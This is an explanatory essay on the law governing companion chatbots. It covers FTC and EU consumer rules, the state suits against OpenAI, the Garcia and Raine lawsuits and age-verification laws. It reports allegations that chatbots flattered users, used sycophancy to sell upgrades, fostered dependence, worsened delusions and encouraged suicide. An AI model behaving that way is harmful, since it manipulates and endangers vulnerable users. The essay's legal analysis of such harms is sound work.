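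The FTC adopted its cooling-off rule for door-to-door sales in 1972, after collecting evidence of high-pressure selling in people's homes. A customer who buys something for $25 or more at home can cancel without giving a reason until midnight on the third business day, and the seller must give her a cancellation form at the time of sale. The rule presumes pressure because the sale takes place at home. Under the presumption of undue influence, the stronger party can show that the other person chose freely, but a door-to-door seller must honour a cancellation even if he applied no pressure.

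The rule is easy to administer because nobody has to establish what happened in the buyer's home. It burdens honest sellers only lightly, since a satisfied customer just keeps the purchase. It does not cover sales made entirely online, by post or by telephone, so it would not help someone who bought through a companion app. Like a hold on a payment, a three-day delay also does less when the persuader is still in contact with the buyer.

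In Europe, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, and since June 2026 traders have had to provide an online function for doing so. The FTC would find it difficult to adopt an equivalent rule, because since 1975 it has had to show that a practice is widespread and hold hearings first. Its "click-to-cancel" rule would have made subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to apply, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits.

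### Investigating before suing

An agency can't show that an injury is likely without evidence, and the companies hold most of it. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots for a study. It can issue such orders without suspecting a violation. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. A company that had never looked for dependence among its users would have to tell the FTC that it hadn't.

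The FTC has since broadened its interest in AI companies. CBS News covers an investigation prompted by wider public concern in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* and the later subpoenas in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

Outsiders can also ask the FTC to act, but the agency doesn't have to. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint about Replika. They alleged that the company advertised unproven health benefits, encouraged emotional dependence, and pushed paid upgrades at emotionally charged points in conversations. The last allegation comes closest to meeting the unfairness test, because it connects users' attachment to a payment.

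Italy moved faster by using data-protection law. In February 2023 its privacy regulator ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It later fined the company €5 million. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) identifies age verification as one of the issues. The regulator could act this early because companies need a legal basis for handling personal data even if no one has been hurt.

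In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, a group of American attorneys general also warned 13 recipients, including Replika and its maker Luka, that they had "serious concerns" about sycophantic outputs. Such a letter isn't binding, but it makes it harder for a company to argue later that it didn't know about the problem. In June 2026 New York and California led a multistate investigation of OpenAI. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York subpoenaed documents on user retention and on activities involving older people as well as minors.

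### The state suits against OpenAI

Kentucky was the first state to sue over a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) covers its case against Character Technologies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, soon after Meta's settlement with states over children's safety. The eight filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains. Texas and California followed.

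| State | Filed in 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance |
| Iowa | October | Consumer Fraud Act, with a separate count on testing autonomous agents |
| Kansas | October | Consumer Protection Act |
| Nebraska | October | Two consumer-protection statutes and the Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act |
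| Montana | October | Consumer-protection and privacy law |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, West Virginia | October | State consumer-protection law |
| Texas | October | State consumer-protection law |
| California | November | Deceptive safety claims, public nuisance |

*OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) sets out the statutes for four of the October suits. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) cover the two later suits.

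The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to keep people talking and make them dependent. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to limit the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values, a demand that goes far beyond chatbots. OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to a user's age.

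The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which gives the most detailed account of dependence, alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to agree with users, imitate empathy and suggest further topics because longer conversations produce training data and sell subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school and was musing about mathematics. ChatGPT told him that he was close to decrypting the nature of the universe and would need the paid version to work out his theory. He upgraded immediately. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

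Some of Florida's other evidence is weaker. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but "yes" is the right answer to many requests. It also relies on the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which the link between heavier use and loneliness was only a correlation.

Florida claims both deception and unfairness. It argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language deceives consumers by implying human characteristics. If a court accepted this, nearly every chatbot would be deceptive, even those whose users know they are talking to a machine. On unfairness, Florida argues that users can't reasonably avoid the dangers because OpenAI does nothing to disclose them. OpenAI could answer that argument by adding a prominent warning, without changing the design.

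Florida also claims unconscionability, which requires an absence of meaningful choice and unreasonably one-sided terms. As evidence, it cites the take-it-or-leave-it terms of use. The state seeks damages, a permanent injunction and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Wilful violations include those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

These suits solve part of the problem that Shavell's model identified. A state can sue on behalf of people who never noticed anything wrong and collect a penalty without proving each person's loss, but it still has to find out about the practice. Florida took most of its examples from newspapers, published research and families' earlier lawsuits, so its case is based largely on harms that were already public.

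An injunction would protect future users from the same conduct and would in effect be a rule set in advance for one company. Florida asks the court to prohibit the practices it describes but doesn't specify how agreeable ChatGPT may be. A judge who agreed with Florida would have to set that limit or risk issuing an order too vague to enforce, like the one against LabMD. Florida's detailed proposals concern data from children under 13, for which federal rules already provide the wording. Eleven states are also suing OpenAI over similar claims, and courts could reach different conclusions about the same product.

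### Europe's vulnerable consumer and the ban on manipulation

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) also allows action before injury. It bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Some practices are likely to distort only the choices of an identifiable group who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could foresee this, authorities judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group.

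The directive also bans aggressive practices, including undue influence, which it defines as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Authorities deciding whether a practice is aggressive consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The provider of a companion app that has recorded a user's bereavement may know more about such a misfortune than a shopkeeper would.

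Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

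Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, loneliness does not count as a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone may experience it, though exploiting it might still breach Article 5(1)(a). So the protection for vulnerable people leaves out the condition that users of companion apps are most likely to have.

The European Commission plans to fill some of the gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. Its 2024 review of consumer law identified manipulative interfaces, addictive design and targeting of personal vulnerabilities as problems. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it binds anyone, so for now European users depend on existing laws.

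### Harm without a single decision

Critics object that these tests depend on finding a misleading claim, a purchase or one bad decision, and relational harm may involve none of them. For example, a user might talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes longer each month until he has stopped seeing his friends. No single conversation causes significant harm, he may never have bought anything, and he can't identify a decision that the chatbot made for him.

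The legal texts contain answers to this objection. The AI Act's preamble says that the significant harm from exploiting vulnerabilities includes harms that accumulate over time. The Commission's guidance on the 2005 directive treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a companion AI's plea to stay could distort that decision even if the user pays nothing. In the United States, a health risk counts as substantial injury, so the FTC need not rely on a user's sadness alone.

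These replies deal with the wording of the law, but an agency would still have to prove that harm is likely. The British trial detected no effect of warm models on depression, anxiety or loneliness after a month. A provider could cite that result, and the agency would need longer studies or the provider's own records to answer it. Deception cases avoid much of this problem because the agency only has to show that the company's claim was likely to mislead. This may be why the states have relied so heavily on OpenAI's advertising, even though most of the conduct they object to occurs in the conversations.

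### The widow's purchases

The widow's best American claim depends on whether the provider earned a commission on the $40,000 investment, which is not clear from her story. If it did, and the companion recommended the investment without mentioning the commission, the omission was probably deceptive, because a user who takes the companion for a friend would want to know that its provider was paid. The FTC or a state could challenge the practice as soon as the app began making such recommendations, and wouldn't have to show that the investment was bad.

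Unfairness would be harder to prove, because it is still unclear whether the $40,000 is lost, and the provider would argue that she could have declined each upgrade. An agency would have a stronger case if the logs showed that the app offered upgrades when she was grieving, as the advocacy groups alleged Replika did.

Cooling-off rights would do little for her in the United States or Europe. The American rule excludes online sales. In Europe she could normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but she would lose that right for digital upgrades if she had agreed to immediate supply and acknowledged that she would lose it. The right to withdraw from financial services doesn't cover investments whose price moves with the market.

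The European directive fits her case better. An authority would judge the app's sales methods by their effect on older or credulous users, and the provider had a record of her bereavement. Consumers harmed by unfair practices can also seek compensation or end the contract. Under the AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) could cover her only because of her age, since the guidelines exclude loneliness. An authority would have to show that the app exploited her age and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which again depends on what the investment is worth. Any fine would go to public funds rather than to her.

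## What have lawsuits over chatbot harms achieved so far?

The states are suing OpenAI mainly over what it told the public about safety. Injured users and bereaved families instead argue that companies designed chatbots in ways that foreseeably led to deaths and breakdowns. Liability is most likely to work where someone has died, because the family is likely to sue and may find a transcript of the whole relationship on the dead person's phone.

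Neither of the two best-known lawsuits over chatbot harms has produced a verdict, and suits make a company more careful only if it expects to lose them. There are still good reasons to rely on them. Nobody has to predict which features will hurt people, and a family can sue without an agency's permission. Liability also covers adults, whom most early rules leave out. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports on seven suits filed in California courts on 6 November 2025, six of them on behalf of adults.

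### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which had invested in the company. She alleged that he had spent his last months withdrawing into sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character.

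The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law could give her a remedy. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue, including claims for wrongful death and violation of Florida's consumer-protection statute. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

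The product liability claim also survived. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained of defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where she complained of the ideas the chatbot expressed. This distinction works for an age check but is harder to apply to a companion's warmth, which is both a design choice and a quality of the words.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, the company compared the case to a 1980s suit against Ozzy Osbourne, in which parents blamed his song "Suicide Solution" for their son's death. Conway replied, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The comparison with a song is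 also weak because a song can't respond to a listener who mentions suicide.

Judge Conway's ruling on speech was provisional. According to the Daily Journal, she wrote that she "is not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech, and The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) says the company lost the point "at least for now". Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped to bring the suit, presents the ruling as a finding that chatbot output is not protected speech, which goes further than Conway did.

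Google and the founders had to stay in Garcia's case. According to Tech Justice Law, Garcia had alleged enough about Google's help in launching the service and its knowledge of the dangers to keep Google in it. This could matter as much as the rulings on products and speech if a small companion company can't pay damages. A wealthy backer that can be held liable also has a reason to ask about safety before it invests.

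In January 2026, less than 15 months after Garcia sued, she and several other families agreed to settle with the companies on undisclosed terms. Because the case ended there, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges can follow or disagree with.

### Raine v. OpenAI and proceeding No. 5431

Adam Raine, a Californian high-school student, died by suicide in spring 2025, aged 16. In August his parents sued OpenAI in the first case of its kind against the company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and isolated him from loved ones. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market for the sake of billions of dollars (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT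 encouraged their son to kill himself*).

More suits followed, and seven of the new plaintiffs asked the California courts to coordinate the cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, granted the request for 12 cases, now known as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, No. 5431. Unlike in a class action, each case remains separate, but one judge handles the shared disputes before trial, which saves money and avoids contradictory rulings.

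OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. So did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman. Her son killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). The order paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over, barring challenges to the complaints and motions about evidence in the meantime. The Raines had to wait with the other plaintiffs, although they had sued first.

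The number of lawsuits has kept growing. On 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told a California judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Four more people or families sued in San Francisco in mid-October, and their lawyers expect these cases to join the coordinated proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, still treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

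Coordination hasn't put every case before one judge. The estate of Adams' son is suing separately in federal court, where a judge in April refused OpenAI's request to pause or dismiss the suit in favour of the state proceedings. Courthouse News reported that he accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. The state and federal courts could reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

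### Is a chatbot a product?

Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, but American courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. If a chatbot is a service, plaintiffs can still sue for negligence. The plaintiffs in No. 5431 claim both strict liability and negligence, so a ruling that chatbots are not products would not end their cases.

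Plaintiffs also have to identify the defect. Their request to coordinate their cases lists memory that stores intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy, attempts to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. Some of these are hard to call defects on their own. A user with insomnia may value a chatbot that is available at three in the morning, and memory makes an assistant more useful to almost everyone.

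California has two tests for a defective design. The first, which the Raines invoke, is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Conversational software is so new that an ordinary customer may not know what to expect from it. The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This resembles the presumption of undue influence and puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the product's test results.

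Plaintiffs can also claim that a company failed to warn them. This claim may be easier to win but would probably change less, since a company can meet the duty to warn by posting a notice. The man who set out to meet Meta's chatbot had seen a warning that the chatbot's information might be inaccurate.

### Does Section 230 protect the provider?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Many suits against social-media platforms have failed because of it. Garcia argued that it did not apply to Character.AI. No defendant had invoked it in the chatbot cases when Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* appeared.

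The companies' reluctance to use this defence is understandable, because a chatbot's reply comes from the provider's own system, whereas a harmful post on a platform is written by a user. According to the Daily Journal's report on the cases, AI companies cannot use the defence in wrongful-death suits. A provider could still try to argue that a reply only reworked what the user or a website had written. That argument would be strongest for a chatbot that repeats a web page and weakest for one that tells a user it loves him.

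### Can a plaintiff prove what the chatbot caused?

Causation is the hardest thing for plaintiffs to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the link between someone else's wrongdoing and the death, though there are exceptions. In California, a defendant's conduct has to be a substantial factor in the harm but doesn't have to be the only one. The Raines therefore need to show that their son probably would not have died when he did without ChatGPT, or at least that it contributed more than trivially. They don't have to show that he was well before he used it.

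OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is to blame for Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury could take those messages as evidence that the safeguard worked, because it kept responding, or that the system detected danger more than 100 times and let the conversation continue.

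Causation can be hard to establish even when no other cause is known, as in the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, states that he had no history of mental-health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This makes the chatbot a more plausible cause, but people who die by suicide sometimes hide their distress. Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, but this repetition can't establish whether the chatbot caused his death.

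Survivors can at least testify. Allan Brooks, whose mathematical delusions feature in Florida's complaint, and Jacob Irwin are both plaintiffs in No. 5431. Two plaintiffs who sued in October, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. These cases are difficult because it is hard to establish the order of events. Someone who is becoming delusional may spend hours with a chatbot because of the illness, and the chatbot may then make the illness worse. Dated logs can help to separate these effects, which most psychiatric evidence can't do. The randomised trials are of little help because they measured average effects over a month in people who mostly had no such illness.

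Causation is even harder to prove when a user harms someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Families of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the gunman's account to the authorities and that public-relations officials overruled it. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the allegation is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue in that case that it could not have foreseen the danger.

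### Can litigation work as regulation?

Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks court cases can do some of a regulator's work. In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, she proposes treating a companion as defective if its maker designed it to maximise engagement and encourage dependence. Courts would decide case by case what counts as a defect, and companies would have a reason to build safer products while users kept the benefits. In a TechRadar interview, *Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool*, she adds that broad doctrines can adapt to new technology faster than detailed rules. Under one such doctrine, unjust enrichment, a court can make a company give up profits it made at its users' expense, which would help where an engagement-boosting design earns more than it costs in damages.

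Lawsuits can also bring documents to light through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side has to hand over relevant records. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects the main dispute to be over safety tests and internal records. *AI Product Liability* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, suggests that plaintiffs in coordinated cases may use these records to show a pattern in a company's design choices, testing and warnings. Fifty families with the same complaint might be able to show that a problem was widespread, which would be hard for one family to do.

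So far the lawsuits have done more to publicise harm than to set standards. The complaints put long extracts from private conversations on the public record, and state attorneys general have drawn on them. This is valuable because the provider would otherwise be almost the only party with the logs. The lawsuits have revealed less of the providers' internal records. Garcia's settlement ended her claim before a trial could make them public, and the order in No. 5431 temporarily suspended disputes over evidence.

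Liability can also discourage a company from looking for harm, unless the law separately requires it to look, because what it finds could come out in discovery. A company that studies dependence among its users, or employs staff who flag dangerous accounts, creates evidence against itself. The families from Tumbler Ridge would have a weaker case if nobody at OpenAI had flagged the account.

Providers have changed their products after being sued. OpenAI published a post about planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and it later introduced parental controls. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025, while Garcia's case was still pending. These changes are substantial, and no court ordered them. But it's impossible to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because in the same few months the companies also faced bad publicity, the FTC's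 demand for information, and California's first chatbot law. The measures mostly concern children, although most of the plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits were adults.

Some plaintiffs want courts to order changes directly. The Adams estate, for example, asks for damages and for safeguards that would also protect people who never sue. A private settlement can require changes too, but if its terms are secret, other companies can't copy them and users can't tell whether the provider has kept its promise. A settlement may still be the right choice for a family that doesn't want to relive a child's death in court, but it does little to set the standards that Gordon-Tapiero hopes for.

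The lawsuits are also slow, and Swift reports that the California litigation could last for years. Many of the complaints concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. A verdict on its design would still guide companies on features such as memory and sycophancy, but only after several generations of chatbots had reached the public.

### What the social-media cases suggest

Lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health are the nearest precedent. They also treat a design that encourages long use as a defect. Federal courts grouped the personal-injury suits together in 2022, and the first state trial was due in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *California cases to watch in 2026*. If the chatbot cases took as long, a first trial would come in about 2029.

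The parties are also fighting over causation. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that in September 2026, before a new round of test trials, the companies and the teenage plaintiffs argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence may suggest another cause of a teenager's depression. Families who sue therefore have to expect a public examination of their private lives, which probably deters some with good claims.

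Meta settled with the states in August 2026. Bernard and Hendrix call the settlement a landmark and note that the states' later complaints against OpenAI make many of the same claims, including that the company collected children's data without proper consent. States don't have to prove what caused one teenager's illness, so private lawsuits alone are a poor measure of what liability can achieve. But the settlement came about three years after states began suing Meta over these issues in 2023.

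### What changes in Europe from December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, removes some of these obstacles. It counts software as a product, which settles the question Conway had to decide from American case law. A European claimant still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them.

The directive counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as an injury. A user who develops a diagnosed psychosis could therefore claim without any physical harm, but someone who has become lonelier or lost touch with friends probably could not.

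It also makes proof easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant would find them excessively difficult to prove, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the defect or link is likely. The provider can rebut either presumption. These rules should help a claimant who can't explain why a model produced a particular reply. It is less clear whether uncertainty about why a person became ill or died counts as scientific complexity, so courts will have to decide.

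Providers also remain responsible for defects they introduce in later updates. A substantial update can count as a new product, so a chatbot released before the deadline may come under the new rules when the company changes the model.

The directive's exclusion of "information" could still remove much of this protection. A provider might argue that the exclusion covers a chatbot's dangerous advice, while a claimant would reply that the fault lies in software that encourages dependence. The claimant's argument resembles Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas expressed in it.

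The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss either, so the widow couldn't use it to recover the $40,000, even if she lived in Europe and could prove that a defective companion chatbot had talked her into the investment.

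## Do age gates protect the people they are meant for?

A lawsuit over a teenager's death can take years and may never reach a jury. An age check happens before the first conversation, and nobody has to prove that a chatbot harmed anyone. However, a gate can let children through or block adults by mistake, and even an accurate one protects only people under the age limit.

### How a provider finds out someone's age

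The cheapest method relies on the user's device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup. When the user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The developer never handles a document or photograph, but Eichen and Leong explain that the law then treats it as knowing the user's age range.

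The signal is only as accurate as the age someone typed in. Reason Foundation's *California's Digital Age Assurance Act should make age disclosure voluntary* (2026) supports the system because it lets parents declare their children's ages without forcing everyone to verify their own. A child who borrows her mother's tablet will appear to be an adult, and the signal may be missing if she opens the chatbot in a web browser.

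Document checks are more exact. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a live selfie, and software compares the two faces. The provider or its contractor then has to handle identity documents. Cryptographic proofs avoid this. An organisation that has already verified the user's age issues a digital credential, and the user's device can later prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name or birthday.

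Facial estimation doesn't identify anyone. Software trained on photographs of people of known ages analyses a selfie and produces an estimated age.

Providers can also predict age from behaviour. For example, an email address used for 15 years probably belongs to an adult. The draft regulations in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require operators to revise their age estimates as new evidence appears, including evidence from the conversations themselves. Repeated talk of high school would count as a sign that the user is a minor. This could catch the child with the borrowed tablet, but software would have to search everyone's private conversations for clues to their age.

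### How often the estimates are wrong near 18

Age estimation is least accurate near the legal age limit. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group that criticises age-verification laws, cited testing by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which software wrongly classified more than 40% of 17-year-olds as adults.

Errors in age estimation make it hard to keep all minors out. Suppose, for illustration, that the software's estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true age, with about two-thirds falling within three years of it. A typical 17-year-old is about seventeen and a half, so he passes a gate set at 18 if the estimate is at least six months too high. The provider can require a higher estimated age, but then it turns away more young adults.

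| True age | Share who pass if the estimate must reach 18 | If it must reach 21 | If it must reach 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12% | 1.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 17 | 43% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 80% | 43% | 7% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 97% |

With the threshold set at 25, almost no 17-year-olds get through, but 93% of 20-year-olds have to prove their age in another way. KGI (2026), a Georgetown University institute, raised this trade-off when New York proposed age-check rules for social media, and recommended changes to balance accuracy against availability. Errors also affect some groups more than others. According to EFF, software in an Australian trial misclassified people with an Indigenous or South-East Asian background and took longer to give them a result.

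Letting a 17-year-old through probably matters less than its frequency would imply, because 17- and 18-year-olds need much the same protection. Letting a 14-year-old through is more serious. In the example this happens less often, but about one in eight 14-year-olds still pass when the threshold is 18.

Regulators differ on how accurate age checks must be. New York's final social-media rules require a low false-positive rate and a method that detects at least 98% of attempts to get round the check, according to Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act*. Colorado's draft requires accuracy in line with industry standards, which would be easy to meet if every competitor used software that mistakes many 17-year-olds for adults.

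### What the laws do with the answer

| Law | Start | Whose age the provider must check | What a minor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Adam's Law | January 2027, with most duties from July | Every user's, unless everyone gets the child protections | Memory and notifications by default, and long sessions |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Account holders' and other users' | Engagement rewards, sexual content and simulated emotional dependence |
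| New York | January 2027 | That of anyone offered "unsafe" companion features | Twelve types of feature |
| Georgia | July 2027 | That of users seeking sexually explicit features | Those features |
| Australia, online safety code | In force | Users' of systems at high risk of producing restricted material | That material |
| GUARD Act, a federal bill | Not enacted | Every user's | AI companions altogether |

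Many state companion laws protect minors only once the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives providers a reason not to ask. Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), removes that incentive. An operator that chooses not to determine ages has to give everyone the child protections, and it can't relax the default settings that only parents may change, including a two-hour daily limit, unless it actually knows that the user is an adult. The option not to determine ages will probably matter most for chatbots on the web, because app developers have to request the age signal anyway.

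If the signal can't establish a user's age, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. By 1 January 2027, the state must adopt regulations that set the detailed test, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The proposed regulations accept facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement of their age. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can't sue over a faulty age check alone.

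Adam's Law also gives companies an incentive to exclude children. An operator that excludes them has to check ages and publish how it does so, but avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. Some companies may find it cheaper to close the service to teenagers than to make it safe for them.

The official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) describes a similar duty to estimate age by "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. Under the draft regulations, a provider couldn't treat someone as an adult based on an inconclusive result, or make a government document the only way to verify age. A form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date could count against the provider.

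New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) makes the restricted version the default. A provider may offer the listed features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. It can accept a user's own word only if she says she is a minor. It must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the provider, and it must delete the data immediately unless another law requires keeping it. The law's definition covers almost any general chatbot that holds a conversation, so it very probably includes ChatGPT, whose coverage under the state's earlier statute was in doubt. The Business Council of New York State objects that the law "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The text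 doesn't ban minors, but a company could shut them out if it found the restricted version too hard to build.

Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* requires much less. A provider has to check ages only before it opens a feature that may generate sexually explicit content. Most of its other duties towards minors depend on whether it knew, or reasonably should have known, that the user was a minor. A 14-year-old could therefore start an ordinary companion relationship without any age check, though the state could still argue that the signs of his age were obvious.

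Australia's code ties the age gate to the provider's own risk assessment, so a provider has a reason to rate its product as medium risk and choose safeguards other than an age check. Fraser and colleagues think the code is strong on accountability and on "locks and blocks" (their term for age gates and filters) but needs more measures against harmful relationships. A companion that avoided sexual and self-harm content could still keep a lonely 13-year-old talking all evening.

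### The federal bill to ban companions for minors

The GUARD Act would ban companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate personal relationships. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Every user would have to verify their age before using a companion, and keep doing so, with fines of up to $100,000 per violation (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill*). EFF expects companies to respond to these fines by restricting or blocking minors more widely than intended.

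The GUARD Act would not let parents consent on a child's behalf. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* that the bill treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike and would deprive both of companions that work as tutors or coaches. Adam's Law is more flexible, because parents can change the default settings and the memory rules differ slightly from age 16. California's governor had vetoed a narrower ban in 2025. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025), that ban covered only companions foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm.

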